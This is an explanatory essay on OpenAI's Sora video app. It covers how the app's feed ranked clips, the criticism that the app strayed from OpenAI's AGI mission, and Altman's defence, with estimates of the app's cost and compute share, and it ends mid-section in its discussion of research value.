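# OpenAI's Sora video app and the charge that it departed from the company's AGI mission

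## What OpenAI launched and how the feed chose videos

Sora was a social video app that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran from 30 September 2025 to 26 April 2026. Users typed a description, received a short video with sound, and could post it to a scrolling feed of entirely AI-generated videos. Within days of the release, some OpenAI researchers and some outsiders asked what the app had to do with the company's mission.

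OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, largely to pay for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models. OpenAI wrote at the time that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. It reorganised again on 28 October 2025, four weeks after Sora came out. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. The Foundation kept control of the business, with 26% of the shares, and the mission stayed the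 same.

### The app and its cameos

The app ran on Sora 2, a video model that OpenAI released the same day. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the app was free, worked only on iPhones, and opened first to people with an invitation in the United States and Canada. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that an Android version would follow.

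Sora worked much like TikTok. Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*, a hands-on account from launch day, describes ten-second clips in a feed that OpenAI's staff had meant to look familiar. The feed was called "For You", the same name as TikTok's, as The Star's *OpenAI’s new video app is jaw-dropping (for better and worse)* (2025) pointed out. Meta had added its own feed of AI clips, Vibes, to its Meta AI app the week before. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, noted that both companies' feeds recommended new videos based on what people had already engaged with.

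Sora's distinctive feature was the cameo, a digital copy of a user's face and voice that the model could place in any scene. To make one, the user read out a series of numbers and moved their head as the app directed. Platformer's reporter, who made a video of his double walking a bulldog through San Francisco, found the face and body surprisingly good but the voice only occasionally right. Each clip took a few minutes to generate. The owner of a cameo decided who else could use it, could withdraw permission, and could see every video it appeared in, including drafts. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters", and the online copy of the launch announcement now uses the newer word. The use of real people's likenesses also led to disputes over deepfakes, though these had little to do with how the feed worked.

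The cameo feature explains much of how the feed ranked videos. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, engineering lead Thomas Dimson recalled colleagues playing with an unreleased image generator. One person would post a duck, the next would put it on somebody's head, and a third would turn the picture upside down. Dimson's team wanted the same chain of "remixes" for video and began work on the app around 4 July 2025. When they added cameos to an internal version, staff filled the feed with clips of one another. The team concluded that people would make videos if making them was easy and their friends were in them, and built the feed around that expectation.

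### From signals to a ranked feed

OpenAI explained the ranking in a short public document. The steps described here come from the version now online, OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), dated 3 February 2026. The list of signals that OpenAI published at launch was the same in substance, except that it did not include the instruction "see less content like this". Digital Watch's *How OpenAI designs Sora’s recommendation feed for creativity and safety*, which summarises an earlier copy, records the same principles. The February text is therefore a fair guide to what OpenAI said in October, though neither version shows how the company changed the algorithm itself in between.

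OpenAI first checked prompts and finished videos against its usage rules. It also kept some permitted material out of the feed, including low-quality clips made mainly to bait engagement.

For the videos that remained, the algorithm could consider the accounts a viewer followed, their own posts, what they had liked, commented on or remixed, their rough location and, unless they switched this off, their ChatGPT history. It could also consider signals about the video, such as its views, likes, comments and remixes, whether people had asked to see less of similar content, and a judgement of whether the video was appropriate. Signals about the author could include their follower count and the record of their earlier posts.

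From these signals, the system predicted whether a video was something the viewer might like to see and "riff off of", meaning use as a starting point for their own video. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that, by default, the feed would favour the videos a viewer was most likely to take as inspiration and would lean heavily towards people the viewer followed or interacted with.

Viewers could then adjust the ranking themselves by typing what they were in the mood for, because OpenAI had used its language models to build a recommender that took instructions in ordinary words. GBH's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) also mentions choosing videos by mood. Sora's feed gave viewers more control than TikTok or Instagram did at the time, but early users found no page for standing preferences, and a typed request seemed to lapse at the end of the session.

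OpenAI also promised to poll users periodically about their wellbeing and give them the option to adjust their feed. The listed signals do not include the poll answers, so it is unclear whether reporting poor wellbeing had any effect unless the user then adjusted the feed.

By default, the app limited how many videos teenagers could see in a day and how long they could scroll without a break, while adults had no default limit on scrolling. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), adults could not start a conversation with a teenager, and parents could use ChatGPT's controls to choose a non-personalised feed.

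How much difference does it make to rank for creation and not for watch time? Take an invented case in which a viewer could see any of three clips next, with these predictions for each. (Clips loop, so a viewer can watch a ten-second clip for longer than ten seconds.)

| Clip | Seconds watched | Chance of a like | Chance of a remix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's tower of cakes collapses | 24 | 30% | 1% |
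| A stranger's dog reads the weather forecast | 14 | 12% | 6% |
| A friend, dressed as an astronaut, orders noodles | 9 | 15% | 5% |

A feed that ranks by watch time shows the cakes first, then the dog, then the friend. Ranking by the chance of a remix puts the dog first, the friend second and the cakes last. If the feed also favours people the user knows, for example by doubling the friend's score, the friend leads with 10, followed by the dog with 6 and the cakes with 1, reversing the watch-time order. If OpenAI's ranking worked as described, its feed was a different product from one that maximises viewing, even with the same videos available.

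### Altman's four principles

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about the app's dangers when it launched. Altman, in *Sora 2*, admitted to "some trepidation" about addiction and bullying, and said it was easy to imagine AI video ending in a feed of slop (cheap generated content of low value) tuned by reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding results. To steer away from that, he gave four principles:

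- **Optimise for long-term satisfaction.** Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their life is better than it would have been without Sora. If they do not, OpenAI will make significant changes, and if it cannot fix the problem it will discontinue the service.
- **Encourage users to control their feed.** People should be able to ask for relaxing or energising videos, for a single interest, or for a limited amount of time.
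- **Prioritise creation.** Taking part should be easy and rewarding for everyone.
- **Help users achieve their long-term goals.** Someone who wants to get fit should see motivating fitness videos. Someone who truly wants to "doom scroll and be angry" can have that too.

The last principle can conflict with the first. Giving an angry feed to someone who asks for one respects their wish, but they may well regret it six months later. Altman answered that OpenAI did not want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent. That view is defensible, but it does not resolve the conflict.

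The promise to discontinue is the hardest of these commitments to turn into a ranking rule. Within days, one commentator objected that OpenAI had no usable training signal for it. A recommender learns by predicting how a viewer will respond to a clip and checking that prediction seconds later, when the viewer has liked the clip or scrolled on. A viewer's judgment of six months of use comes only once, after thousands of clips, and doesn't show which ones helped or harmed. The app will also have changed by then. The usual workaround is a proxy, a quick measure that tends to correlate with later satisfaction. But finding a good proxy takes data that a new app lacks, and Dimson conceded that it is very hard to write a recommender when you have no data and do not know how the platform will evolve.

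This objection seems right about the ranking, but the principle could still serve as a test of the whole product, because OpenAI could ask users in a survey whether they were better off without knowing which videos had helped. The test would still have been weak, since Altman did not say who would run the survey, whether OpenAI would publish it, or whether it would count people who had already left. The first users reached six months on 30 March 2026, less than four weeks before the app closed.

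### Was the feed built for engagement?

OpenAI's central claim was that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app to maximise creation, not consumption. The same commentator replied that the feed's inputs looked much like those of any other app: likes, comments, views, follower counts and past behaviour. That is true, although OpenAI did not list the exact scrolling movements and pauses that TikTok is known for tracking. The omission is weak evidence that Sora didn't use them, because OpenAI wrote only that it "may consider signals like" the ones it named.

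Similar inputs do not prove a similar aim, however. A like can be evidence that a viewer will remix a clip or that they will keep watching. OpenAI's wording did not make clear which quantity the system was designed to raise. "Like to see and riff off of" joins two predictions, and the company gave no weights for them. In the invented case above, suppose the score adds the chance of a like to the chance of a remix and then doubles the friend's total. The friend scores 40, the cakes 31 and the dog 18. The collapsing cakes move from last place to second because people like them, even though almost nobody would make anything from them. This formula and the earlier one both fit OpenAI's description, and nobody outside the company could tell which was closer to the truth.

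The app's design encouraged people both to react to videos and to make their own. When a user liked a video, animated emojis appeared on the screen, a small reward for reacting that did not help anyone create. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, told Sequoia Capital that after a person had watched a few videos of one kind, the app sometimes interrupted the feed to suggest making one. He contrasted this with casinos, whose curving, windowless floors keep gamblers from having to make decisions. Designers who wanted only to maximize viewing time would have little reason to interrupt the feed.

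OpenAI's revenue plan gave it a stronger reason to keep its word than good intentions alone. Dimson had written ranking code at Instagram and defended its original purpose. Under the old chronological order, an account that posted twenty times a day buried a friend's single photo, and early tests of the ranked feed led people to post more. Dimson said ranking could go wrong later, when the feed opened up to strangers' posts and the pressure to sell advertising grew, because a company that earns from ads gains from mindless scrolling. Sora carried no ads. OpenAI's only stated plan for revenue was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its compute, so it stood to earn when people created videos, not when they watched them. OpenAI could still change this plan, and promised only to be open about any change.

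OpenAI's denial did not cover engagement in the wider sense. Engagement optimisation means ranking content by how much viewing, liking or returning it is likely to produce. Remixing is also a form of engagement, since someone who spends two hours putting friends into dance routines spends that time in the app. Enthusiasts told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that the real draw was making videos, and that they lost surprising amounts of time to it. The evidence supports OpenAI's narrower claim that it did not set out to maximise passive viewing, but not the idea that the feed ranked videos without regard to how much people used the app.

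### Would most people create anything?

OpenAI built Sora's feed to inspire people to make videos, which assumed that ordinary users wanted to. Thompson at first doubted this, citing an old rule of thumb that 90% of users in online communities consume, 9% edit or distribute, and 1% create. By that rule, Meta had the better plan because Vibes served the 90%. Thompson liked Vibes, called Sora a parlour trick, and soon tired of Sora's feed. If the rule held, the feed would serve a small minority and bore everyone else, and OpenAI would eventually have to give the rest something to watch.

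A week later, Thompson described "a complete 180" in his view in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, prompted by Sora's lead over Vibes in the App Store charts and by what its users said they enjoyed. He now suspected that the 90/9/1 rule reflected how hard it had been to make things. Sora let people make a good short video by typing a sentence, without the equipment, skill and time it used to take. Altman agreed when the two spoke that month. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that "30-something percent" of active users had been active creators in the first few days.

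The team's figures were higher still. Sahai said that almost everyone who got past the invitation screen made a video on their first day, that people who came back created something about 70% of the time, and that 30% of people posted to the feed. Altman's number must measure something different, perhaps the share of people who posted, which would be consistent with Sahai's 30%. Either way, the share was many times the 1% the old rule predicts, so on this point the early evidence favours Thompson's second opinion over his first.

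The 70% figure is weaker evidence for the claim about the feed than it looks. It covers only visits by people who chose to return, so it would still be 70% if ninety of every hundred people who joined lost interest and the other ten made a clip on seven visits out of ten. It also doesn't account for time, so a visit counts as creative even if someone generates one clip and then scrolls for an hour. And it comes from the first weeks of a free app, when many users were people who had sought out an invitation to try something new. Sceptics predicted that the novelty would fade once people noticed how few strangers watched their clips, and no figure from October could show whether they were right.

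OpenAI's launch announcement had presented Sora as an app to use with friends. But when Thompson asked whether it was a social product or an entertainment product, Altman said it was mostly entertainment, though small groups were sharing funny clips among themselves more than he had expected. He added that economic incentives had pushed social products in general towards entertainment.

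## The charge that the app departed from OpenAI's mission

Most of the people who accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission were outside the company, but its own researchers had mixed feelings about the app. Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch reported their posts on 1 October 2025, the day after the launch. John Hallman, who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a language model), called AI feeds "scary" and admitted he felt some concern when he first learned of the release, but thought the team had done the best job it could "in designing a positive experience". Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, shared this "mix of worry and excitement". He found Sora 2 technically amazing, but thought it "premature to congratulate ourselves" on avoiding the pitfalls of deepfakes and other social apps. Field (2025), in *I’ve fallen into Sora’s slippery slop*, also quoted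 Barak's caveat that a company can only know so much about a product before people use it.

Rohan Pandey, who had left OpenAI after helping train GPT-5-class models, was more pointed. In a post, he used the launch to recruit for Periodic Labs, where, according to his website, he is "teaching machines to do science". He stood to gain from contrasting the two companies, so his post is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff thought.

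Outsiders were blunter, and Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* listed "a betrayal of the mission" among the main reactions of the first week. The charge is one of mission drift, an organisation's gradual move from its stated purpose towards other aims, such as revenue or growth. Critics combined at least four arguments in this charge, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

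### Opportunity cost

The simplest complaint was that OpenAI had spent talent and chips on entertainment. The political writer Matthew Yglesias joked that AI could cure cancer "or make a bunch of videos where people break glass bridges". Altman had invited the comparison in September, when he wrote that, without more compute, OpenAI might have to choose between curing cancer and teaching children. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) found an instant meme maker hard to reconcile with that warning. In *OpenAI’s Sora Makes Brain Rot. It Could Be Huge*, Olson (2025) told Americans living near data centres that their higher electricity bills were paying for "a new social-media time suck".

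The argument holds only if chips and researchers are scarce, OpenAI would otherwise have used Sora's share of them for work closer to its mission, and that work would have done more good than anything the app brought in.

The shortage of compute is the easiest part of the charge to establish. When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the app was using significant compute while every frontier AI company was short of it for both research and products.

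It is less clear that the mission lost the computing power that Sora gained. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's processing power to a new model before it announced the closure. The model, code-named Spud, ran coding and enterprise products. Science does not seem to have benefited much. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI for Science, announced his departure on the same day as the head of Sora, Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported. A Chinese account of the cuts, 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), lists AI for science alongside video among the "side quests" that OpenAI downgraded or closed. So the critics were right that OpenAI could use Sora's chips for something else, but it chose to use them for other commercial products. Coding models may well do more for AGI research than a video feed does, but missing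 out on that benefit is a much smaller loss than missing out on a cure for cancer.

The last premise depends on how much the app earns, because if its revenue paid for more chips than it used, more would be left for research. Altman defended Sora with this argument.

### Incentives

Other critics worried more about how running Sora would change OpenAI than about what it cost. Their argument applies even if everyone at the company meant well. A feed survives only if people come back to it, so its managers track use. They then see a change that raises use as an improvement and a safeguard that lowers it as a problem, especially when competitors who skip the safeguard gain users. After a few hundred small decisions of this kind, the company has revenue that depends on a feed nobody set out to build.

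In NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025), a former OpenAI employee worries that companies competing for AI video "will bend the rules to stay competitive" and that society could suffer for it. Hank Green, who makes science videos on YouTube, suspected that OpenAI was preparing to sell advertising, the Daily Dot reported. His suspicion had some basis, since Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, had earlier led Facebook's advertising business.

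OpenAI could answer that it planned to charge users for making videos rather than sell viewers' attention. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that market forces stop most social media companies from keeping promises like Altman's, but that OpenAI might resist them for a while because Sora was "more of a side business".

Later events fit Lowe's view better than the critics'. In the first weeks OpenAI tightened its rules, and regular users told NPR that videos of celebrities had become harder to make. Commercial pressure eventually reached Sora. The Verge, in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* reproduces, described a company "in a frenzy to turn a profit, or at least lose less money". But OpenAI responded by closing the feed, which a company that depended on its feed for income could not have done. Still, Sora lasted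 less than seven months and never became important to OpenAI's income, so its history is little evidence of what would have happened to a successful version.

### Direct harm

Some critics would have objected to Sora even if it had cost nothing and OpenAI's incentives had been perfect. They thought that the product did more harm than good, and that a company whose purpose is to benefit humanity should not sell such a thing.

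The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar argument in a letter to OpenAI, which it also sent to Congress. J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that his biggest concern was the threat to democracy when "people can't really trust what they see". He also said women were facing harassment from fetishised videos that got past OpenAI's ban on nudity. In Transformer's *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*, the head of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, feared that footage of real atrocities would become less convincing as evidence. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, formerly of TikTok's trust and safety team, told NPR that she worried less about one fake swinging an election than about "a baseline erosion of trust".

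Yglesias, who made the most careful version of the case, did not want to ban AI video or feeds of it, since in a free society some people will always make money from low-quality content. "On some level, that's fine," he wrote, but on another, equally important level it was not. The distinction matters for OpenAI because its mission commits it to more than obeying the law.

Several people pushed back. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee well known on X, saw a moral panic around short videos. He accepted the old criticism that people think less well in a culture built on video than in one built on text, but was not sure that short clips were much worse than television, or that AI slop was worse than slop made by humans. He conceded that a feed of only AI video was a worse product than one that mixed human and AI work. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, pointed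 to good uses of AI feeds as well as bad ones. A former OpenAI engineer told NPR that releasing Sora was the right business decision even if it added to the collapse of a shared sense of reality: "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have."

The engineer's claim is plausible, since Meta had Vibes and Google had a video model, Veo 3. It reduces OpenAI's share of the blame for the harm. But any company can say this about any product, and OpenAI has always justified its own work on AGI by arguing that it matters who builds it.

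A better reply draws on the critics' own examples. Most of the harms they described came from realistic clips that people reposted to TikTok, Instagram and X. OpenAI could have caused many of the same problems by releasing Sora 2 as a video generator with no feed. The direct-harm argument therefore counts more against the model and its cameos than against the decision to run a social network, which is what most people meant by betrayal.

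### Did OpenAI still expect AGI soon?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked why a company would spend staff time and intellectual energy on Sora if it expected AGI within the current US presidency, which ends in January 2029. He treated the app as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed about AGI, so his question applies even if Sora is harmless.

Altman had compared the release of GPT-5 to the first test of an atomic bomb. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, Newport argued that a company that still thought its technology would soon run large parts of the economy would not be chasing small sums from deepfakes of historical figures wrestling. He concluded that OpenAI had discovered that its technology, though powerful, was not powerful enough "to deliver a new world all at once".

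The strength of the charge depends on how much effort OpenAI diverted. If a company were three years from AGI and its progress were proportional to its effort, moving 1% of that effort to a video app for the whole period would delay AGI by about eleven days, and moving 20% would delay it by nine months. A company in a close race might accept the first delay for money or publicity, but would be unlikely to accept the second. Altman replied on X that "almost all" of OpenAI's research effort was going to AGI, which suggests that few researchers were diverted. He left out the chips that ran the app, which turned out to be the larger cost.

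Even a large diversion of resources would not prove that OpenAI had departed from its mission. If the main obstacle to AGI is the price of compute, a company that expects AGI soon has more reason to seek money quickly. Newport also wrongly assumed that OpenAI would make money by selling advertising alongside the videos, when Sora carried none.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's further conclusion, that the technology had fallen short, now looks wrong. Masley objected at the time, in *Slop implies capability*, that an AI app able to overtake TikTok and Instagram in downloads, even briefly, was a sign of fast progress. Within a year OpenAI had stronger evidence of progress. By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company had classed its forthcoming model Astra as having critical capabilities in cyberattack, the top level in its own safety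 framework. Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower question remains, because a company can have rapidly improving models and still not act as though AGI is three years away.

### What the Charter commits OpenAI to

All four arguments appeal to OpenAI's mission. The fullest statement of what the company promised is its 2018 Charter, which sets out principles for making sure that AGI benefits everyone.

The direct-harm argument has the strongest support in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company "to avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity". Because the clause names AI as well as AGI, it covers a video app today. It is less clear how much harm would breach it. Almost any widely used technology harms somebody, and "harm humanity" seems to mean something larger than a bad feed, though a general loss of trust in video might qualify.

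Critics worried about incentives could cite OpenAI's statement that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and its promise to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. But the same passage also supports the defence, because OpenAI says in it that it expects to need "substantial resources".

Critics rarely quoted the clause in OpenAI's charter that bears on opportunity cost. In it, OpenAI says it expects AI to affect society broadly before AGI arrives and will try to lead in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise". Social video fits the expertise, but it is hard to see how it is directly aligned with the mission unless one accepts Altman's defences. Even so, the clause does not commit OpenAI to staying out of other areas.

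No clause in OpenAI's Charter rules out consumer products, entertainment or making a profit. A ban on consumer products would also apply to ChatGPT. Some former employees told TechCrunch that consumer products could serve the mission, and nothing in the Charter contradicts them.

OpenAI's older documents are stricter. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Someone who holds OpenAI to that sentence can fairly call Sora a departure from the mission. But the drift began years before this rather visible example of it, at the latest when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

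### The restructuring review

The charge came at an awkward time for OpenAI, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, were deciding whether to let it reorganise its business. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), they wanted to make sure that the company stayed true to the purpose for which its founders had set up a nonprofit. OpenAI gave formal notice of the plan on 10 and 13 October, within two weeks of launching Sora. The app looked like a bid for TikTok's audience, which did not help OpenAI show that its mission still governed its business.

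The review was about much more than Sora, and it had already changed OpenAI's plans. The company had first proposed to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business, and it gave this up, according to Delaware News (2025), after pressure from both attorneys general. The final terms with California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Several bear on the mission:

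- The new public benefit corporation has the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish the Charter.
- On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
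- The corporation must report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission.

Probably none of this would have stopped Sora. The memorandum does not mention video, feeds or entertainment. The strict rule about shareholders applies only to safety and security, so the directors remain free to weigh profit when they decide whether to use chips for an app. Deepfakes or compulsive scrolling might count as safety issues, but, as Not For Private Gain complained, OpenAI has never published how it interprets "safety and security". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally asked for models to be delayed, but the public does not know which ones.

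The annual report could in principle have made OpenAI explain how a product like Sora served its mission. OpenAI had not yet published the first report in September 2026, five months after the app closed.

### The departures that did not come

If OpenAI's researchers saw Sora as a betrayal of the company's mission, some of them could be expected to leave. Matt Parlmer predicted on X that there could be "a big wave of OpenAI departures in the next month or two". Staff had just sold $6.6 billion of their shares, and he reasoned that people who had joined to cure cancer could now afford to quit rather than work on a slop machine.

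No wave of resignations over Sora became public that autumn. Some junior researchers may have left partly because of Sora without making the news, but nothing on the scale Parlmer described took place.

Senior people did leave the following year, but in different circumstances. 智东西 counted at least 11 departures of executives and project leaders between April and mid-July 2026, and linked them to OpenAI's decision to cut side projects and concentrate on business customers. One was Bill Peebles, who had run Sora. He announced on 17 April that he was leaving, a few weeks after the company decided to shut the project down.

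## The defence that the app would pay for and advance AGI research

Altman answered a complaint posted as a joke on X. The post, which Platformer reproduced, depicted him asking for "7 trillion dollars and 10GW to cure cancer" and, two weeks later, launching "AI slop videos marketed as personalized ads".

The joke drew on Altman's essay *Abundant Intelligence* (23 September 2025). He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute (data centres that draw that much electricity), AI could "maybe" cure cancer or teach children, and he warned of having to choose between them. He did not mention $7 trillion, and Sora carried no advertising. He was arguing for building more data centres, not proposing how to share out the existing ones. Still, he had told the public that cures might depend on compute, so it was fair to ask why some of it was going to comic videos.

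Altman replied within two days of the launch. He wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital for AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort was going to AGI. He added that it was also nice to show people new products, "make them smile, and hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

Altman said more in October in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with two partners of the venture capital firm. He said that when chips run short, OpenAI almost always gives them to research before products, and that Sora would take only a small part of the total. He conceded that Sora did not look relevant to AGI, but he would bet that world models, which predict how a physical scene changes over time, will matter more to AGI than people think. He added that many people had once thought ChatGPT irrelevant to AGI too. He also said that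 OpenAI sometimes moves some chips away from research for a while when a new feature goes viral, and Sora was the obvious candidate for this exception that month.

Altman's defence contains four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Sora would earn money for research | Income above the cost of running the app |
| Sora would help OpenAI raise money in other ways | New ChatGPT subscribers, or investment that would not have come without Sora |
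| Sora would use little compute | A small share of OpenAI's chips, with no research held up for lack of them |
| Sora would help to build AGI | Research results that OpenAI got because it ran the app |

An app that loses money may still be worth running if it attracts investors or teaches researchers something important. Using little compute limits the damage if the other claims for the app fail, but it isn't a reason to run the app.

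### Why Altman expected to charge for each video

A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second contains 300 pictures, which must be consistent so that, for example, a dog keeps the same markings when it turns round. Video models typically start from random noise and refine the whole clip over many passes, relating each part of the picture to other parts and other moments. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, each Sora clip took minutes to make and required much more processing than text or images.

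OpenAI had to pay to generate each Sora clip, whereas TikTok's users film their own, and one TikTok clip can carry advertising to a million viewers. Suppose a Sora clip cost 50 cents to generate and each viewing brought in one cent from advertisers. OpenAI would need 50 viewings to break even, but a clip made for three friends who each watch it twice would get only six. Altman told Stratechery that so many people were making memes for three friends that "there is no ad model that can support the cost". He told a16z that some people did this hundreds of times a day, and that OpenAI would probably have to charge for each generation.

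Altman had already warned users about this in *Sora update #1*, posted three days after the launch. He wrote that people were generating far more video than OpenAI had expected, often for tiny audiences, and that the company would have to "somehow make money for video generation". He also planned to share some of that money with the owners of characters that users put in their clips, which would have left less for OpenAI.

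The feed's design added to the cost. OpenAI had built it to inspire remixes, and each remix meant generating a new clip, which costs more than showing an existing one. The more remixes the feed inspired, the more the company had to spend, and users of the app could make about five clips a day for free.

Most of Sora's revenue came from people who paid $20 or $200 a month for ChatGPT and got longer or better videos as part of the plan. Many of them would have subscribed anyway, so Sora's income is hard to measure. Published estimates of its lifetime revenue count only in-app purchases, so they are not a reliable guide to what it earned.

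### Downloads, users and losses

Sora was popular at first, reaching a million downloads in five days although it was open only to invited iPhone users, Sherwood News reported. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives monthly estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures: 2.5 million downloads in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. ForkLog pointed out that the fall came over the holidays, when people with new phones usually install more apps. Spending in the app fell by 32% in January.

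Downloads are a better measure of curiosity about an app than of its use. The most quoted figures for Sora's use and cost come from a Wall Street Journal investigation of March 2026, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, the app grew to about a million users, soon dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered, while costing OpenAI about $1 million a day.

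The user figures are better supported than the loss figure. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua cites the web analytics company Similarweb for the fall to below 500,000 users. In a sentence quoted by the games site Kotaku, the Journal cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter for the loss of "roughly a million dollars a day". Dozens of later articles repeat that number without adding evidence for it.

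Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives a much higher user count, an average of 4.7 million in March 2026. That figure is monthly and includes anyone who opened the app once, while the Journal's is daily. If both are about right, monthly users opened Sora on about three days on average.

The reported loss of $1 million a day across 500,000 daily users is $2 per user per day. OpenAI would have needed another $60 a month from each user to break even, three times the price of a basic ChatGPT subscription. Even if the true loss was half as large, Sora was not paying for research.

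### How much compute did Sora use?

We can use the same figure, a loss of $1 million a day, to roughly test Altman's claim that Sora would take only a small part of OpenAI's compute. If the loss was steady, it came to $175 million over the 175 days from the launch to the closure announcement.

OpenAI does not publish its compute spending. The nearest substitute is what it paid Microsoft, mostly for research and for running its products. This was $17.2 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). At that rate, OpenAI would pay Microsoft about $8.2 billion over 175 days.

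$175 million ÷ $8.2 billion ≈ 2.1%

The daily loss surely varied, and it was probably higher in the autumn, when more people used the app. If Sora lost $3 million a day for the first 60 days and $1 million a day after that, the total would be $295 million, or 3.6%. The loss also understates the cost of running the app, because income covers part of that cost. But OpenAI also bought compute from other companies, and its spending was growing fast, both of which would lower the percentage. These figures exclude the cost of training Sora 2. A few per cent seems a reasonable estimate for running the app, which supports Altman's claim.

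OpenAI closed Sora to save compute even though the app used only a small share of it. One reason is that OpenAI had no spare chips, so even a few per cent affected whether it could serve another paying customer. The larger reason may have been that Sora could lead to a product that used far more compute. Its team had proposed training a new model to generate videos inside ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in a hundred of them (an invented figure) had made videos on a given day, at the same loss of $2 each, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a day, or nearly $6 billion a year. That is about a third of what it paid Microsoft in 2025.

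### Disney and the other investors

The best evidence that Sora could bring in money indirectly was a deal with Disney, announced in December 2025. Disney was to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos over three years and invest up to $1 billion in OpenAI. At the reported rate of loss, $1 billion would have kept the app running for 1,000 days, most of the deal's term. Disney would have received a stake in return, so the money was not profit, but Altman had said that OpenAI needed capital. The amount was small for OpenAI, equal to about three weeks of its payments to Microsoft.

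OpenAI never received the money from its deal with Disney. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) described the deal as a handshake, and eWeek's *From 1M Downloads to Shutdown* cited Reuters' sources as saying that the transaction had not closed. Disney's teams were still working on Sora projects the evening before the shutdown announcement.

It is harder to tell whether Sora impressed other potential investors. By March 2026 OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* argued that unprofitable, energy-intensive products would inevitably be cut first. Closing Sora also removed a source of copyright and safety disputes that might have worried investors. By then the app was probably hurting OpenAI's case to investors, even if it had once helped.

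There is also no visible sign that Sora brought many people to ChatGPT, which missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The missed target is weak evidence, since ChatGPT might have fallen further short without Sora.

OpenAI did need capital, and that need has grown. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, put its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at more than $10.9 billion. Its revenue comes mainly from business customers. Advertising, which many people had expected in Sora, arrived in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by August was on course to bring in $1 billion a year.

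### Did the app help research?

The idea behind Altman's bet on world models is plausible. To continue a video of a ball rolling behind a box, a model has to keep track of the ball while it is out of sight and bring it out on the other side at the right speed. A model that did this reliably for all sorts of scenes could let a robot try an action in simulation before risking it in a real kitchen.

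This is a reason to train video models, though, not to run a social network. OpenAI could have built Sora 2 and learned the same lessons without releasing an app. The app helped the research only if its users supplied something the researchers could not get otherwise.

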